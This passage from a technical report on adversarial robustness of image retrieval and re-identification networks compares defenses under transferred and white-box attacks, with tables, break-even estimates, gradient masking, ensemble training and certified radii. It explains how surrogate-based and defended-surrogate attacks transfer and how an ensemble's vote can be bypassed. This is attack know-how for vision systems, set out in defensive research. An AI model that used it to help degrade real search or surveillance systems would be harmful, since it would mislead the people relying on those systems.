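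Each defended network loses least to attacks from its own undefended original, as the diagonal shows. The defended ResNeXt-50, for example, loses 0.5 points to perturbations from the original ResNeXt-50 but 4.6 to 8.1 points to those from the other originals. Its training set contained perturbations computed on the original ResNeXt-50, so it had effectively been trained on this attack, which makes the off-diagonal results a fairer test.

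Using those, the break-even shares are:

| Target | Cost in clean mAP | Gain under transferred attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 34.0 to 45.8 | 1.8 to 2.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 25.1 to 45.4 | 3.1 to 5.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.8 | 24.5 to 43.0 | 4.1 to 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, triplet | 8.0 | 19.9 to 29.5 | 21 to 29% |

Here, an attacked search means one whose gallery images have been altered. An attacker who could change only one photograph would do less damage, so the break-even share would rise.

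White-box tests support the opposite decision. When Bouniot and colleagues attacked a metric-preserving network directly, its mAP was 2.6, compared with 3.2 for the undefended network. On that evidence, the defense lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness, so no share of attacked queries could justify it. But if the attacker has only ordinary surrogates, the defense may make up for the lost accuracy when one search in fifty is attacked.

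This protection could be short-lived. An attacker who learned of the defense could train another metric-preserving network as the surrogate. White-box attacks on such a network succeed, so the attacker could easily find perturbations, but whether they would transfer to another metric-preserving network is untested. Bai and colleagues also did not test the defended networks against the momentum attack or attacks using several surrogates at once, both of which worked better against undefended targets.

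### The Dual-Invariant defense under transferred attacks

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested their Dual-Invariant defense against queries perturbed using six ordinarily trained surrogate models. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ran for 16 steps. The table gives mAP under FNA, the strongest white-box attack they tested. OSNet is a small re-identification network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

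| Surrogate | ResNet-50, Market-1501 | APNet, Market-1501 | ResNet-50, Duke | APNet, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.5 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 66.5 | 72.3 | 53.6 | 59.1 |
| OSNet | 67.0 | 72.6 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| APNet | 66.6 | 72.0 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| ViT | 62.7 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 56.9 |
| White-box attack | 32.0 | 37.4 | 26.0 | 29.6 |

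The transferred attacks lowered mAP by 0.7 to 5.9 points, compared with 29 to 37 points for the white-box attack. The other two attacks, SMA and the single-guide attack, gave almost the same results.

The best surrogate was always the ViT, the only transformer, although one might expect it to be the model most similar to the target. Against the defended ResNet-50 on Market-1501, perturbations from the ViT lowered performance by 5.9 points, compared with 2.7 for those from an undefended ResNet-50. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues do not explain why. Operators should not assume that an unusual architecture will keep perturbations from transferring.

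The paper presents the table as evidence that its new components improve resistance to transferred attacks, compared with Metric AT, the same adversarial training without them. On Market-1501 with ResNet-50, the full defense leads Metric AT by 1.7 to 2.1 points under transferred FNA, but it also leads by 1.3 points on clean images. The components therefore reduce the damage from the attack by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. On Duke, the lead is 0.7 or 0.8 points under attack and 0.8 on clean images. When perturbations transfer this weakly, the network with better clean accuracy also does better under attack, and most of the full defense's 3.6-point white-box advantage on Market-1501 no longer matters.

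The experiment included no undefended target, so the gain from the defense is unknown. Based on the relative loss of clean accuracy, the break-even share for ResNet-50 is at least 13 percent on Market-1501 and 20 percent on Duke. A closer estimate needs a value for the undefended network from another study. Bai and colleagues found that transferred attacks reduced the mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 to between 24.7 and 38.7 on Market-1501. Combined with the defended network's 65.8 under attack from a ResNet-50, this gives a break-even share of 20 to 27 percent. The estimate is rough because their attacks changed the gallery instead of the queries and used a smaller budget. A larger budget would probably harm the undefended network more, which would lower the share.

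The defense with much better white-box results lowers clean mAP by ten points, while metric-preserving training with a cross-entropy network lowers it by one or two. By this estimate, the first defense would therefore have to face several times as many attacks to be worth using. A proper comparison would run the same transferred attacks on both defended networks and on their undefended originals. This would require no new method, because the networks and attacks already exist.

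### Surrogates that have themselves been defended

All the surrogates so far were undefended, which makes the test easier for a defended target. An ordinary network relies partly on faint image patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. PGD alters the patterns that the surrogate relies on, and the perturbation transfers if the target relies on them too. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on these patterns, which helps explain why perturbations aimed at them have little effect on a defended target.

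A defended surrogate should give the attacker perturbations that transfer better. Since it also ignores the faint patterns, PGD has to alter features that remain useful under attack, and another defended network is likely to use some of the same features. Such a surrogate isn't hard to obtain, because Zhou, Zhao and colleagues have published their code, as have Zhou and Patel, and the standard training images are public.

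None of the experiments above tests this case. The small losses in the Dual-Invariant table therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know or doesn't care that the target is defended. Against a better-informed attacker, accuracy could be anywhere between the transferred and white-box results, a gap of 31 to 35 points on Market-1501.

### Defenses with no transfer results

Most defenses can't be compared this way because they have no reported results against transferred attacks. The 2021 paper that introduced REST and ACT deliberately left out transferred attacks. Zhou and Patel evaluated hardness manipulation with the same white-box attacks, and Tian and colleagues also used them for CA-TRIDE. The robustness figures given earlier for Panum and colleagues' single-image training, CLIP encoders and place recognition are also from white-box attacks. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric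 Learning* covers only white-box attacks too.

Every robustness figure in this report for a defended network on CUB, CARS196 or SOP is for an attacker with full access to the network. The measurements of transferred attacks on defended networks all come from re-identification, where networks are usually trained with an identity classifier. It is unclear how well these results apply to product search, particularly because the triplet-trained network in Bai and colleagues' experiment lost more clean accuracy to the defense and kept less mAP under attack than the other three networks.

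The MetaDefense results of Yang and colleagues probably count as transferred attacks too. Their fixed perturbation lowered the defended network's mAP by 28.8 points, a much larger loss than in either table above. We therefore can't assume that adversarial training makes a network resistant to transferred attacks.

*RobFR* (2020), a face recognition benchmark, tests ordinary and adversarially trained models with both white-box and transferred attacks. It measures whether an attack can push a pair of photographs across the "same person" threshold, either to hide an identity or to imitate one. Its results therefore describe individual yes-or-no decisions and can't be converted into R@1 or used in the break-even formula for a ranked search.

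### Whether white-box results bound transferred ones

Zhou and Patel treat white-box results as a lower bound on accuracy under transferred attacks, since an ideal white-box attacker could always submit the transferred image. This gives $T_d\ge W_d$, where $T_d$ is the accuracy under transferred attacks and $W_d$ is the accuracy under the worst possible perturbation of each query.

The results above agree with this wherever the white-box and transferred attacks had the same goal. But PGD searches for the worst perturbation and may not find it, so its result can replace $W_d$ only if two conditions hold.

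A white-box attack gives a lower bound on performance under transferred attacks only if it optimizes the right objective, and does so well. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a white-box attack on the classifier of an undefended ResNet-50 left an mAP of 52.9, but attacks on distances, transferred from three other networks, left between 24.7 and 38.7, up to 28 points lower.

Wang and colleagues show that even PGD with full access can fall well short of the worst case. Against one undefended model on Duke, their PGD baseline reduced R@1 to 22.9, while their trained generator reduced it to 1.2 with the same budget. On Market-1501, PGD reduced AlignedReID's R@1 to 10.2 and the generator reduced it to 1.4. They do not report the number of steps or the loss used for PGD, and a better-tuned version might have matched the generator. The gap is still a reason not to rely on a single white-box attack.

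The target's gradients must also be informative. Some defenses hide or distort them, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a network might round its inputs or outputs, so that a tiny change in a pixel doesn't affect the result and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the measured accuracy is high even though damaging perturbations exist. An attacker can find them by running PGD on a smooth surrogate. If a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box attack with the same goal and budget, masking is a likely reason, so transfer tests are a useful check on white-box tests.

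Zhou and Patel point out that adversarial training with an ordinary encoder doesn't obviously mask gradients. The Dual-Invariant results support this, since white-box attacks did far more damage than transferred ones in every case. However, this check is only as strong as the surrogate models, which were all undefended.

Even a perfect bound would limit only the damage to a defended network and would not show its gain over an undefended one. Accuracy under a transferred attack ($T$) normally lies between white-box accuracy ($W$) and clean accuracy ($C$), for both the defended ($d$) and undefended ($u$) networks. The gain $T_d-T_u$ can then be anything from $W_d-C_u$ to $C_d-W_u$. For the Dual-Invariant ResNet-50 on Market-1501, that range runs from 32.0 − 78.5 = −46.5 to 68.5 − 0.2 = +68.3 points of mAP, so white-box results alone can't establish whether the defense helps.

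The experiment on handwritten digits has the same problem on a smaller scale. If PGD found the worst perturbations, a transferred CA+ attack on the EST network would leave candidates between percentiles 30.7 and 50. With LeNet as the surrogate, the transferred attack left candidates at 35.1 on the undefended network. EST might have made no difference, or it might have improved on that result by 15 percentiles.

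### Training several networks together

One defense, which *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* calls Ensemble Adversarial Training (EAT), already uses perturbations computed across several networks.

1. Divide the training images into as many equal parts as there are networks.
2. Give each network all the parts except one, with a different part left out each time. The networks should then learn somewhat different features.
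3. For each network's training images, run PGD on the whole ensemble. Every step adds up the gradients of all the networks, so the perturbation moves the image's embedding away from its clean position in all of them at once.
4. Update the network on a weighted mixture of its loss on clean images and its loss on these perturbed ones.
5. At test time, let each network predict a label and take the most common answer.

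The metric loss compares images with a learned representative of each class, not with other images. Training used a budget of 16/255 and testing used 8/255, both with ten PGD steps. Each cell below gives R@1 on clean images, then under the white-box attack. "Single network" means ordinary adversarial training adapted to the same loss.

| Dataset and network | Undefended | Single network | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|
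| CUB, MobileNetV2 | 53.3 / 7.2 | 53.2 / 18.0 | 52.8 / 24.0 |
| CUB, BN-Inception | 55.0 / 11.5 | 53.7 / 21.8 | 55.9 / 25.5 |
| CARS196, MobileNetV2 | 51.4 / 5.5 | 40.0 / 14.2 | 54.7 / 22.8 |
| In-Shop (clothing), MobileNetV2 | 61.0 / 16.3 | 57.3 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 43.2 |

EAT kept nearly all of its clean accuracy, and on CARS196 it exceeded the undefended network's. If this result held up, the break-even share would be close to zero. But the white-box test looks weak, because the undefended networks kept an R@1 of 5.5 to 16.3 under it, whereas the embedding-shift attack with 32 steps at the same budget reduced an undefended ResNet-18 on CUB to 0.0.

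The vote may also mask gradients, since it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Averaging the networks' embeddings would have been simpler, but the paper rejects it because an average is differentiable and "might give the attacker an advantage". Hiding the gradient doesn't remove any damaging perturbation. An attacker can still attack the sum of the individual networks, as step 3 does, and submit the result to the vote, where fooling two networks out of three is enough.

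Some evidence suggests that the vote isn't responsible for all of EAT's robustness. On CUB, each network in the ensemble was more robust on its own than the networks trained with the other defenses. But three individually trained networks with a vote scored 17.9 under attack, compared with 24.0 for EAT and 21.5 for a version in which all networks trained on the same images. If those three had no adversarial training, the vote and the extra networks would account for more than half of EAT's improvement over the undefended score of 7.2. If they were adversarially trained, the vote added nothing to the 18.0 that a single network scored.

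EAT could plausibly help against transferred attacks, since each network trains on perturbations that come partly from other networks. These surrogates are also defended, a case the re-identification experiments don't cover. But all the networks in an ensemble share one architecture, and any two networks in an ensemble of three share half of their training images. An outside attacker's surrogate would differ much more from the network under attack. A test would need perturbations from networks outside the ensemble, used against both the ensemble's vote and its individual members.

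### A guarantee that ignores what the attacker knows

*RetrievalGuard* by Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) computes a radius around each query within which no perturbation can change whether the top result is correct. This certificate holds whether the attacker has the model's parameters, a good surrogate or neither, and gradient masking doesn't affect it because the proof doesn't depend on any attack.

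The method replaces the embedding of a query with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If two images differ slightly, their noisy copies overlap almost completely, so their averages can't be far apart. For embeddings of length one, a perturbation $r$ can move the average by at most

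$$\|g(x+r)-g(x)\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|r\|}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\|r\|$ is the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Let the nearest correct candidate be at distance $d_1$ from the averaged query and the nearest wrong one at $d_2$, with $d_1$ the smaller. By the triangle inequality, the top result stays correct as long as the query moves by less than half the gap. It is therefore safe from every perturbation with

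$$\|r\|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{d_2-d_1}{2}.$$

In practice, the system averages a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of with certainty. Each search also requires many passes through the network. The noise reduces accuracy because the network has to recognize noisier images than it would normally receive.

The certified radius is small compared with the attacks in this literature. If the gap is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.031, about the length of a change of 8/255 in a single pixel value. An attack at the usual budget may change all 150,528 values by that much, for a total length of 12.2, about 390 times the radius.

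Adding more noise would not close this gap. Embeddings of length at most one are never more than 2 apart, so even if the classes were perfectly separated, the certificate would need a $\sigma$ of at least nine to cover every perturbation at 8/255. Noise at nine times the full range from black to white would leave nothing of the image. *RetrievalGuard* can therefore guarantee a correct top result against very faint perturbations, however they are computed, but against the usual budget an operator still has to rely on measured robustness.
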